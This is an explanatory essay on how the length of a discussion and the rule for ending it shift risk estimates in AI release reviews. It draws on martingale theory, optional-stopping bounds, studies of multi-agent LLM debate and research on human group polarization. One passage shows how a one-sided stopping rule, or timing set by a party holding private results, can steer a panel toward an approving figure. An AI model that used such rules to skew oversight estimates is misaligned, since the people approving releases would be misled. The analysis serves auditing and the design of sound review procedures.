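# How the length of deliberation and the rule for ending it affect risk estimates in AI-assisted review

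## What is being measured when a discussion changes a risk estimate

Deliberation about risk is any process in which people, AI models or both revise an estimate of how likely a harm is, after more reasoning or after seeing what others think. One proposed use is in deciding whether to release an AI system. A panel receives test results and a description of a harm, such as criminals using the system to break into a company's network and demand a ransom. Each member states a probability. The members then argue and revise their numbers repeatedly, until someone ends the discussion and passes a figure to whoever approves the release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues for numerical estimates because they can be compared with a limit, such as the US aviation rule that a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight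 hours. It is therefore important to know whether the panel's figure depends on how long the members talked and on what made them stop.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran a panel similar to this one. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI help would change a ransomware attack on a small company: how many attackers try it, how often, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Forecasters with strong track records then led an online discussion, and the experts gave a second, final set of estimates. The researchers also simulated five experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas. The simulated experts answered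 only once, because a further round had not significantly changed the quality of their estimates in early trials. The human panel's estimate of the added risk was far higher than the simulated panel's, in places more than ten times as high. This design can't show how much the extra round contributed to the gap, because people and models differ in many other ways.

### Forms of deliberation and rules for ending it

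The length of a deliberation is usually measured in rounds, and in each round every participant speaks or revises once. In the simplest form of deliberation, a single model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the length is the amount of text it writes.

In a Delphi study, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their numbers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds typically take three to four months, and they replaced the experts with models to save that time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks.

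Open discussion drops Delphi's anonymity and questionnaire. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) point out in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that some members then have more influence because they talk more, persuade better or refuse to change their minds, whereas Delphi keeps influence closer to equal.

Two further forms come from AI research. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, with no outside judge. In judged debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are, and the judge decides. Researchers often compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer.

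The stopping rule is the condition that ends the discussion. The most common is a fixed number of rounds. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, counts two rounds in the early work on multi-agent debate and three to five in later work, and attributes the use of fixed rounds to ease of implementation. Other panels stop when participants agree, either by giving the same answer or by giving estimates that are close enough together. A stability rule ends the discussion when answers stop changing from one round to the next, which can happen while participants still disagree.

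Threshold rules end a debate when a measure of evidence or confidence passes a preset level. In Morandi's version, after each round, a separate model scores how closely the debaters' positions align. The rule keeps a running total of how much better those scores fit a debate that has converged than one that has not, and it ends the debate when the total crosses an upper or lower boundary. Debates that cross neither boundary end at a hard cap, typically six or eight rounds.

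A discussion can end without a decision. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, add referral, which hands an unresolved case to a human reviewer or a higher body. Their system pools the models' stated probabilities and keeps every answer whose pooled probability clears a threshold, which the researchers set using questions with known answers. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it; otherwise a person takes the case. The researchers designed the system to catch wrong consensus (unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer), which an agreement rule treats the same as correct consensus.

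The choice of stopping rule also affects what researchers can learn about the effect of length. Morandi observes that models tend to agree in the first round on easy questions and may still disagree after five rounds on hard ones. If discussion ends when the models agree, the long discussions are mostly the hard cases, so a finding that they end in worse answers may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the discussion. Isolating the effect of length requires an experiment that holds the questions fixed and varies the number of rounds.

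### Five changes that are easy to confuse

Suppose three reviewers put the chance of a harm at 5%, 10% and 30%. The mean of their estimates is 15% and the median is 10%. After a discussion, all three settle on 15%, which leaves the mean unchanged but raises the median by half. If the panel reports its median and the limit for release is 12%, the system would have passed before the discussion but fails after it. This can happen without any reviewer presenting new evidence.

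The **signed shift** is the change in an estimate from before discussion to after, including its direction. In the example, it is +10 points for the first reviewer, +5 for the second, −15 for the third, 0 for the mean and +5 for the median. A claim that discussion "raises risk estimates" means little unless it is clear which of these shifts it refers to. Probability theory is relevant to the individual reviewers' shifts because the successive estimates of someone who updates correctly form a martingale, a sequence with no predictable drift.

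The mean and median differ here because one reviewer's estimate is far above the rest, which is a common pattern. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a curve with a long upper tail fitted most sets of first estimates better than a symmetrical bell curve did. Their tasks asked for many kinds of positive quantities. Estimates of a small probability can have the same shape, since they cannot fall below zero but can easily be ten times too high. An analyst who thinks in ratios could also average the logarithms of the three estimates, which puts the starting point at about 11.4% and makes settling on 15% a rise again.

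**Convergence** is a fall in the spread of estimates within a group, whatever happens to their average. The three reviewers converged completely, from a range of 25 points to none. Suppose the harm would follow 10% of releases like this one. The reviewers' average individual error then fell from 8.3 points to 5, but the panel's mean remained 5 points too high. *Crowd control*, a study of how people use one another's estimates, describes the same pattern in earlier experiments. When people saw one randomly chosen estimate from their group, individual accuracy rose because the estimates converged, but collective accuracy did not rise.

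Convergence can also make a risk estimate look more certain than it is. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, feedback reduced the difference between personas running on the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points per task, but the difference between panels built on different models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the gap between models indicate uncertainty better than the final spread, which counts against any rule that stops a panel because its members' estimates have converged.

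**Group polarization** is the movement of a group's average further in the direction it already leaned. Social psychologists named it in the 1960s, after experiments in which discussion made groups more daring or more cautious than their members had been beforehand. For a risk estimate, the direction of the lean depends on the reference point. A panel with a mean estimate of 15% leans toward "no harm" if the reference point is an even chance, so polarization would lower the mean, say to 8%. If the reference point is a release limit of 1%, the same panel leans toward danger, and polarization would raise the mean. Researchers have to fix the reference point before looking at the results, because otherwise they could count any movement as polarization.

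Polarization also differs from a steady push toward one answer, which need not follow the group's initial leaning. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), which used debating models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search, found that debate beyond two rounds pushed the cases that were still ambiguous toward a mistaken verdict of "irrelevant".

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a panel is well calibrated, about one in ten of the harms it rates at 10% will happen. Measuring calibration requires a long series of estimates, so a single discussion is not enough, however careful it is. The panel's own records contain the other four quantities.

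**Confidence growth** is a rise over rounds in a participant's stated probability of being right, or of winning the argument. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2013) studied 29 pairs of men who judged which of two brief displays contained a target and rated how sure they were. Confidence rose during the session, and it rose faster in pairs who could talk than in pairs who only saw each other's ratings. Participants who could talk were more confident on average but individually no better at spotting the target. Judging displays is very different from estimating the risk of a ransomware attack, but the experiment does separate confidence from accuracy.

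When reviewers become more confident, their risk estimates can fall, rise or stay the same. If a reviewer goes from 70% to 90% sure that a system will not cause a certain harm, their risk estimate drops from 30% to 10%. If a colleague goes from 70% to 90% sure that the harm will occur, their risk estimate rises from 70% to 90%. A third reviewer might narrow the plausible range from 2–30% to 8–12% while keeping the same best guess of 10%. Evidence that long discussions make participants more confident is therefore not evidence that they raise panels' risk estimates, since a panel may become certain that a system is safe.

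### Scoring an estimate against what happened

When outcomes are known, researchers score estimates with one of two formulas. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who estimated a 10% risk of harm scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the harm does not occur and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

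Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened. An estimate of 10% gives a log loss of −ln(0.90) ≈ 0.105 if the harm does not occur and −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.303 if it does. If a reviewer says 0% and the harm occurs, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

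Calibration alone is a weaker test, because an uninformative forecaster can pass it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope, but tells us nothing about who it will be. It is more useful to hear from a forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each, including the eventual winner, even though that forecaster is worse calibrated.

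Brier scores can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 50 with even odds and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the rest averages about 0.125 (lower is better). One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10, and so looks better.

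A reviewer can get a better Brier score by ruling a danger out. If the true chance of a harm is 0.1%, a forecast of zero has a slightly better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.3%, because it is closer in absolute terms. *The problem with the Brier score* objects to this kind of result and argues that for small probabilities the ratio between forecasts matters more than the difference. Log loss reflects the ratio, but one surprise can dominate the average.

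### Why rare harms leave so little to check

The probabilities at issue in AI oversight can be very small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. The median was much higher, at 62%, for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

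If one panel stops early and estimates a 0.1% risk of harm per release, and another talks longer and estimates 0.5%, a hundred harmless releases would barely distinguish the two estimates. That record would have a 90% chance of occurring if the first were right and a 61% chance if the second were. For a thousand harmless releases, the chances would be 37% and under 1%, and the longer discussion would appear to have produced the worse estimate. Seismologists have the same problem but more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined how well scores can separate forecasts when the true probability is 0.001, using 2,000 to 20,000 cases at a time.

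AI panels have nothing comparable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, contrasts flood models, which insurers can check against flood records, with models of catastrophic AI harms that have not happened. Also, if a panel blocks a release, nobody finds out whether the release would have caused harm. Many of the quantities are conditional, such as the chance that an attacker with given skills beats a given defence. Lorenz and Fritz note that any single attack, successful or not, is consistent with a wide range of success rates.

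Researchers therefore test deliberation mostly on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked their model panels to predict the success rates of AI agents on published hacking tests, and the two strongest models had a typical error of between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. An error of that size is small for a success rate of 40% but far too large to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* had people judge whether published research findings would hold up when repeated, and 80% of individuals moved toward the correct answer after feedback and discussion. In an earlier environmental study with the same procedure, the share was 67%. These figures are encouraging for discussion in general, but they come from questions that someone could answer by knowing the field or spotting a flaw in a paper, and one well-informed member can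 lead a group to the correct answer on such questions. A group estimating the chance of an unprecedented harm may have no such member, and it cannot tell whether the person pushing hardest for an estimate is well informed.

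## What probability theory predicts about longer deliberation

Rare harms have too few recorded outcomes to show whether a longer discussion improved an estimate. Probability theory offers a check that doesn't require outcomes, because it limits how a coherent reviewer can expect their estimate to change. A reviewer is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and they update them by Bayes' rule when they learn something new. Such a reviewer can expect their estimate to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

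### Why a coherent reviewer cannot expect to drift

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a harm at 10% and is about to see a test result. The result will be alarming 60% of the time if the harm is coming and 20% of the time if it is not. The chance of an alarming result is therefore 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 24%. By Bayes' rule, an alarming result would move the estimate to 0.06/0.24 = 25%, and a reassuring one would move it to 0.04/0.76, or about 5.3%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%, the same as the original estimate.

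This works for any test. The chance of a result, times the estimate after seeing it, equals the chance that the result and the harm both happen. Adding these up over all possible results gives the chance of the harm, which is the current estimate. So the current estimate is the average of the possible next estimates, weighted by how likely each is. The same argument covers any fixed number of rounds. In symbols, E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at round t] = pₜ, which is the definition of a martingale. A reviewer who foresees that another hour of discussion will raise their estimate from 10% to 15% should say 15% now.

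The rule restricts little besides the average. In the example, the estimate falls 76% of the time, so it is not a sign of bias if most estimates in a run of reviews drop slightly, provided that a few rise sharply. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates would show a fall from 10% to about 7.7% here, even though the reviewer did nothing wrong. Estimates also spread out as evidence accumulates. If the evidence eventually settled every case, 90% of reviews would end at 0% and 10% would end at 100%. A well-informed individual's estimates should therefore move toward the extremes over a long deliberation.

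Estimates can also drift toward the truth without breaking the rule. If the harm is coming, the reviewer's expected estimate after the test rises from 10% to 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 5.3% = 17.1%. If it is not, the expected estimate falls to 9.2%. The rise is larger than the fall, but harmless cases are nine times as common, so the two changes cancel when averaged over all cases.

*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the rule into a test for language models. Across many questions, it fits a straight line to predict the change in a model's stated belief from its starting belief. The slope is zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive slope indicates belief entrenchment, the paper's term for high beliefs tending to rise further and low ones to fall further. The test needs no known answers, so it suits rare harms. However, a first reading that is too high by chance tends to drop next time, so random error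 in that reading pushes the slope down and can hide entrenchment.

Even without bias, real reviewers may not closely resemble the coherent reviewer. An ideal reasoner sees every implication of the evidence at once, so it has no reason to change its estimate during a discussion that brings no new facts. People and language models find implications by talking, so their estimates can legitimately change. These changes should still have no predictable direction, but that depends on reviewers judging fairly what further thought is likely to turn up, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee.

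### What a choice of stopping rule can and cannot do

A review need not run for a fixed number of rounds, and someone might hope to create drift by choosing the moment to stop. The optional stopping theorem sets out when this fails. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be a martingale, and let T be the round at which discussion ends. Then E[p_T] = p₀ under two conditions:

- T is a *stopping time*, meaning that the decision to end after a given round depends only on what the participants know by then.
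- The process cannot run away. It is enough that T never exceeds some fixed number of rounds, or that discussion is certain to end and the estimates stay within fixed limits.

Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but amounts of money have no such limits. This is why doubling the stake after every loss can seem to beat a fair game, although it works only for a gambler who can run up unlimited debt.

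Suppose a reviewer starts at 10% and stops when the estimate reaches either 2% or 50%, a pair of boundaries like those in Abraham Wald's sequential test. If the evidence comes in pieces small enough that the estimate lands on a boundary without jumping past it, the average final estimate is still 10%. The chance x of ending at 50% therefore satisfies 50x + 2(1 − x) = 10, which gives x = 1/6. Raising the upper boundary to 90% cuts the chance of a high ending to one in eleven, again with no change in the average.

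A one-sided rule looks more dangerous. Suppose a reviewer who wants to approve a release starts with an estimate of 10% and keeps going until it falls to 5%, with no upper boundary or deadline, and that the evidence would eventually settle the question. Every review then either reaches 5% or climbs toward 100%. If y is the chance of reaching 5%, then 5y + 100(1 − y) = 10, so y = 90/95, or about 95%. The reviewer nearly always gets the number they wanted, even though their estimates are coherent.

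The 5% estimate is also calibrated, in that one in twenty of the approved releases causes harm. Out of 1,000 such reviews, 100 concern a release that would cause harm. The rule approves about 947 releases, including about 47 of those 100. An auditor who looks only at finished reviews sees 947 estimates that fell from 10% to 5% and none that rose. The other 53 reviews never ended, and their estimates are near 100%. Real reviews have deadlines, so an audit of this kind of rule has to include the reviews that ran out of time.

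In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined how far a reasoner can raise an estimate by choosing when to stop. If a coherent reasoner starts at probability p, the chance that their estimate ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q, whatever stopping rule they use. If they stop on reaching q, the optional stopping theorem implies that their average final estimate still equals p. Cases that reach q contribute at least q times their probability to that average, and the rest contribute at least zero, so q times the chance of reaching q can't exceed p.

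From a starting estimate of 10%, a reviewer determined to raise the alarm can reach 50% in at most 20% of reviews and a release limit of 12% in at most 83%. At most one in nine harmless releases could ever show an estimate of 50%. The estimate that no harm will occur starts at 90% and can reach 95% in at most 0.90/0.95 of reviews, or about 95%, which is the rate the one-sided rule achieved. A review can be designed to produce small moves more reliably than large ones, but no design guarantees either.

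The bound assumes countable additivity, the requirement that the chance of getting one of infinitely many separate results is the sum of their individual chances. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld show that a reasoner who drops this requirement can sometimes be sure in advance that they will raise their own estimate. This exception doesn't affect a panel with a finite list of possible findings and a deadline.

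The stopping-time condition is much easier to break. Suppose a coherent estimate starts at 10% and moves to 5% or 15% with equal chance. A chair who reads the minutes afterwards and reports the lower of the starting and final figures will report 5% half the time and 10% the other half, an average of 7.5%. No one could have applied that rule during the discussion, because whether 10% is the low point depends on what happens next. In *Stopping to reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) analyse similar cases, in which an agent cannot tell, when the later moment arrives, that it has arrived. A company that holds private test results and asks to close the discussion creates a similar problem, because the timing then depends on facts the panel lacks.

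### Noisy readings

The guarantees so far apply to a reviewer whose estimate changes only when the evidence does, but real estimates also vary randomly. Suppose a reviewer's considered view stays at 10%, but the figure they state each round follows a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 4 points. A figure below 5% is then more than 1.25 standard deviations below their view, which happens about 10.6% of the time. Over five independent rounds, the chance of at least one such figure is 1 − 0.894⁵, or about 43%. Over thirty rounds, it is above 96%.

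Noise removes the protection that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld proved, so a patient chair who can stop on any low reading is sure to get one eventually. When a coherent reviewer reaches 5%, the risk given their evidence is 5%, but when a noisy reviewer's reading drops below 5%, it averages about 3.1% while their considered view is still 10%. If the panel stops at the first reading below 5% and otherwise reports the fifth reading, its average reported estimate is about 7.5%, a quarter lower than the considered view, even though nobody has learned anything.

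The 43% depends on the errors being independent from round to round. A reviewer who remembers their last answer and repeats it has strongly correlated errors. In the extreme case, the chance stays at 10.6% no matter how many rounds follow. Language models that answer afresh each time are closer to the independent case, while those that can read their earlier answers are closer to the correlated one. Either way, it helps to compare the average of all the readings with the threshold. With five independent readings, the average falls below 5% only about 0.3% of the time.

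### Arguments that people count more than once

The standard measure of an argument's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the argument's evidence is if the harm is coming than if it is not. In the test example, an alarming result was three times as probable in the harmful case, so its likelihood ratio is 3, and it raises odds of 1 to 9 (10%) to 3 to 9 (25%). If another member then restates the argument and the reviewer treats it as new evidence, the odds triple again to 1 to 1 (50%). A third hearing, treated the same way, raises them to 3 to 1 (75%).

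A reassuring argument of equal strength, with a likelihood ratio of one third, lowers the estimate from 10% to 3.6%, then 1.2%, then 0.4%. The estimate moves toward whichever side has more speakers or keeps arguing longer.

Even if people repeat alarming and reassuring arguments equally often, the errors do not cancel out over many reviews when the harm is rare. In the test example, if the panel counts whichever result it gets three times, an alarming result raises the estimate from 10% to 75%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 1.4%. The average is then 0.24 × 75% + 0.76 × 1.4%, or about 19%, nearly double the true rate. From a start of 0.1%, the same triple counting gives an average of about 0.54%. An estimate near zero can rise much further than it can fall, so over-counting inflates estimates of small risks on average, even though most individual reviews end lower than they should.

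How much a restated argument should count depends on how the reviewer arrived at it. Two reviewers who reach the same argument separately, from different data, supply more evidence than one, while a reviewer who repeats what a colleague has just said adds almost none. Panels of AI models often fall between these cases and are harder to assess, because copies of one model share their training and tend to produce the same argument without consulting each other.

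### Agreement through averaging

Discussion can also bring estimates together even if no one offers an argument. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member replaces their estimate every round with a weighted average of everyone's estimates, and the weights stay fixed. The estimates always converge on a single value if each member gives some weight to their own estimate and every member influences every other, directly or through others.

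Suppose the three reviewers from the earlier example, who start at 5%, 10% and 30%, each give half the weight to their own estimate and a quarter to each of the others. After one round, their estimates are 12.5%, 13.75% and 18.75%. The range shrinks to a quarter of its size every round, so by the third round it is under half a percentage point and all three estimates are close to 15%. If everyone instead gave half the weight to the reviewer who started at 30% and a quarter to each of the others, the panel would agree on 18.75% after one round. The final figure depends on the first estimates and the weights, and further rounds add no evidence. If the panel stops when its members agree, that agreement reflects how readily they defer to one another.

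Averaging can also waste evidence. Suppose two reviewers both start at 10% and each independently finds an alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both now say 25%, so the average is also 25%, but combining their evidence properly would give 50%. If both had read the same test report, however, 25% would be right and 50% would be the double counting described above. The reviewers cannot tell which case applies from the two numbers alone, so they have to say where their estimates came from. This is the best theoretical argument for discussion over simple pooling.

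DeGroot's model assumes fixed weights, which is unrealistic because people learn whom to trust during a discussion and sometimes refuse to change their estimates. The model is most accurate for procedures in which participants share only numbers.

### A model in which debate is neutral

Language models in multi-agent debate usually exchange answers, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models that case. Each language model has a positive weight on each of K possible answers, one of which is correct. Its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that sum to one, and uses them to draw an answer. The chance that it gives a particular answer equals its belief in that answer. In the next round, it adds one to an answer's weight for each time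 that answer appears among the answers it receives and its own previous answer.

Choi and colleagues proved that a model's belief in the correct answer is a martingale if the debaters whose answers it sees have beliefs that average to its own. Suppose the model puts weight a on the correct answer out of a total weight S, so its belief is p = a/S. After it sees n answers, c of them correct, its belief becomes (a + c)/(S + n). Each debater answers correctly with probability equal to its own belief, so the expected value of c is the sum of those beliefs, which is np if they average p. Since a = pS, the expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p.

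The symmetry condition requires that the beliefs of the debaters a model can see average out to the model's own. It holds when identical models all see one another, when each model sees only itself, and when identical models form separate groups that never communicate. It can fail when three models are arranged in a line and the outer two see only the middle one. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a lucky first round leaves the three models' beliefs in the correct answer at 50%, 40% and 25%. On the next update, the first model's belief is expected to fall to about 48% and the third's to rise to 27.5%, each moving toward the middle model's.

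This martingale differs from the one that governs a coherent reviewer. A coherent reviewer who receives informative evidence drifts toward the truth on average within each kind of case, as the 17.1% and 9.2% showed, whereas average belief in the correct answer stays the same in the debate model. The proof does not depend on the answer being correct, so it also applies to every wrong answer. The models treat random draws from their own beliefs as new evidence, which is another form of the repeated-argument error. This does not change the average belief because the draws favour each answer exactly as much as the models already do.

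Beliefs still become harder to change, because total weight grows every round and the same set of answers moves them less each time. Luck in the first round can therefore determine the outcome. If five identical models start with a belief of 50% and a weight of 2, a first round with four correct answers raises every model's belief to 71%, and a first round with only one correct answer lowers it to 29%.

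Choi and colleagues conclude that majority voting accounts for nearly all the benefit of multi-agent debate. If five models are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 68% of the time. Under their assumptions, debate can reduce this gain because it makes the models more likely to be right or wrong together. With a starting weight of 2, a calculation over the possible first rounds gives an accuracy of about 65% for a vote taken after one round of debate, although each model is still right 60% of the time. In their experiments, too, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did worse with debate, averaging 76.9% across seven sets of questions when they only voted, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five.

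The evidence that individual accuracy stays flat is more mixed. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of single debaters as essentially flat over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed by about a point or less on four of the seven sets, but it fell by between four and five points on arithmetic and grade-school maths, and on formal logic it fell every round, from 49% to 40%. A neutral process would rarely produce a steady decline of that size over 126 logic questions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a null hypothesis, the result expected if debate only mixes answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the hypothesis implies, but the newer Qwen3-4B kept gaining over a vote as the rounds went on.

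Two of the assumptions are plainly false of real debates. Models read each other's reasoning, and a good reason can count for more than one vote. Panels also mix members who differ in knowledge and stubbornness. Choi and colleagues partly cover mixed panels, with the case where everyone sees everyone and all have the same total weight. The panel's pooled belief is then a martingale even though individual beliefs are not. Equal total weight means that everyone's belief is equally hard to change, which could be guaranteed for few real panels.

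### How debate could drift toward the truth

Upward drift requires something that favours correct answers over wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed how large the effect could be by using the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as a model gave it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. This method is impossible when the answer is unknown, so later papers look for a usable substitute.

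In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model states a confidence score along with its answer, and the other models add that score, instead of a full vote, to the answer's weight. Suppose models are right 60% of the time, and their average confidence is 0.8 when they are right and 0.5 when they are wrong. Correct answers then receive 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or about 71%, of the expected weight, which pulls belief toward the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues state as a theorem that belief in the correct answer must drift up whenever confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

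Their proof wrongly treats the average of a ratio as equal to the ratio of two averages, and the theorem fails as stated. Suppose wrong answers always carry a confidence of 0.5, while correct ones carry 0.01 or 1 with equal chance. Correct answers are slightly more confident on average (0.505), so the theorem's condition holds. Yet for five models with a starting weight of 2, the expected belief in the correct answer falls in the next round, because each extra unit of confidence has less effect than the one before. The conclusion does hold under the stronger condition that correct answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

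Whether stated confidence meets either condition has to be tested, and Zhu and colleagues note that models often express high confidence in wrong answers. They therefore trained their models with rewards for accurate confidence. The trained Qwen2.5-7B beat a majority vote by 0.2 to 3.9 points on eight benchmarks. The training used questions with known answers, and a risk panel has few of those. Researchers have also found that confidence can grow during a long discussion for reasons unrelated to accuracy, in both people and models.

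Zhu and colleagues also try to improve the starting point, by sampling ten answers and picking a varied five to open the debate. Their argument assumes that a more varied set always makes success more likely, but that assumption can fail in the counting model. Variety helps most when the common answer is wrong. If eight of the ten answers are correct and the other two are different mistakes, a varied five must include both mistakes, so only 60% of its answers are correct, compared with an average of 80% for a random five. On the full set of MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% when it started from varied answers without confidence scores, and 76.4% with a plain vote.

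*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for private critique, the judgement a model forms after reading the others' reasoning. The critique adds a fixed total weight, m, divided among the possible answers. Its advantage, δ, is its expected weight on the correct answer minus mp, where p is the model's current belief in that answer and mp is the weight the answer would get if the critique only reflected that belief. Under the symmetry condition, expected belief in the correct answer rises each round by δ/(S + C), where S is the weight already accumulated and C is the weight one round adds.

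Because S keeps growing, the guaranteed gain increases only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With S = 10, C = 6 and a constant δ of 0.2, the first five rounds add about 4 points and the next five add less than 2. The models' answers also become more alike, which weakens any vote. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Together, these two effects should make accuracy rise early, peak and perhaps decline. The value of the information another round might bring determines where the peak falls and whether that round is worth running.

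The mathematics does not require δ to be positive. Liu and colleagues estimated it by counting how often models changed their answers after one round of discussion. On a set of school competition problems called MATH500, a Qwen3-4B model with ordinary training went from right to wrong 7.5% of the time and from wrong to right 5.8% of the time, so discussion made its answers worse on balance. After training on pairs of conflicting solutions, the model corrected more answers than it spoiled in the first round, but it still lost accuracy on these problems over further rounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that wrong solutions, which were consistently longer than right ones, came to dominate the text the models were reading.

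*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the neutral result with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, in which debate beats a vote. In Hu and colleagues' model, an unseen concept governs every answer, and a single response that fits the true concept especially well can pull the others toward it. Yoa and colleagues therefore have one leading model answer alone and consult others, one at a time, only when its confidence is low. This design breaks the symmetry condition, which only removes the guarantee of neutrality. The predicted gain in accuracy depends on further assumptions: that a consulted model often has a good answer, that seeing a good answer makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting does no harm otherwise.

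Hu and colleagues also assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. But models with the same training data share mistakes, so several of them may offer the same persuasive wrong answer, and the updating rule would not stop the group from amplifying it. In mathematics, a critic can catch such an error by redoing a step. An estimate that a harm has a 2% chance of occurring has far fewer steps to redo, so a critique advantage measured on maths problems may not carry over to risk estimates.

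## Experiments on human discussion groups

When members of a group lean the same way before a discussion, they usually lean further that way afterwards. An outsider can therefore often predict which way the discussion will move their estimates, which should not be possible for a coherent reviewer to do with their own. Social psychologists have reproduced this shift since the 1960s, but most of their experiments measured opinions or willingness to gamble, and few varied how long the groups talked.

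### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students a set of "choice dilemmas". Each describes someone who must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that has a better outcome if it succeeds. In one, a football captain can choose a play that will almost certainly tie the game or a play that will either win or lose it. Participants state the lowest chance of success at which they would advise the riskier option. Stoner's students answered alone and then discussed each dilemma in groups until they agreed unanimously. The groups accepted lower chances of success than their members had, on average, when answering alone. Psychologists named this the risky shift.

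In the standard design, members answer privately, discuss, reach a group decision and answer privately again. The final answers help to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who only went along with the group. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, found that private answers shifted as much as group decisions did, and that the shift was still there two to six weeks later. People who answered twice without a discussion did not shift. This counts against the explanation, described by Zajonc and colleagues, that people accept more risk simply because they are seeing the problem for a second time.

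The term "risky shift" is too narrow, because groups sometimes shift toward caution. Goodman's *Risky Decisions by Individuals and Groups* (1970) reports that a later study by Stoner, with at least 30 groups, found a significant shift toward risk on six of twelve dilemmas and toward caution on two. One of those two concerned a man with severe abdominal pains who was about to board an overseas flight. Initial attitudes to risk also vary between populations. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes a comparison in which Americans started out inclined to take risks and became more so, while Taiwanese participants started out cautious and became more cautious.

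In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect can occur without a risky choice. French students who discussed President de Gaulle, whom they already viewed favourably, came to view him more favourably. Students who discussed Americans, whom they viewed unfavourably, became more negative. The term "group polarization" covers all these cases. *Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) collected ten published studies, all of which found that discussion made positions more extreme. It gives the following averages from three of them.

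| Topic and participants | Scale | Before | After | Movement as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle, French students | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Americans, French students | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Race relations, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 11% |
| Race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |
| Dilemmas on which people lean toward risk | 1 (risky) to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
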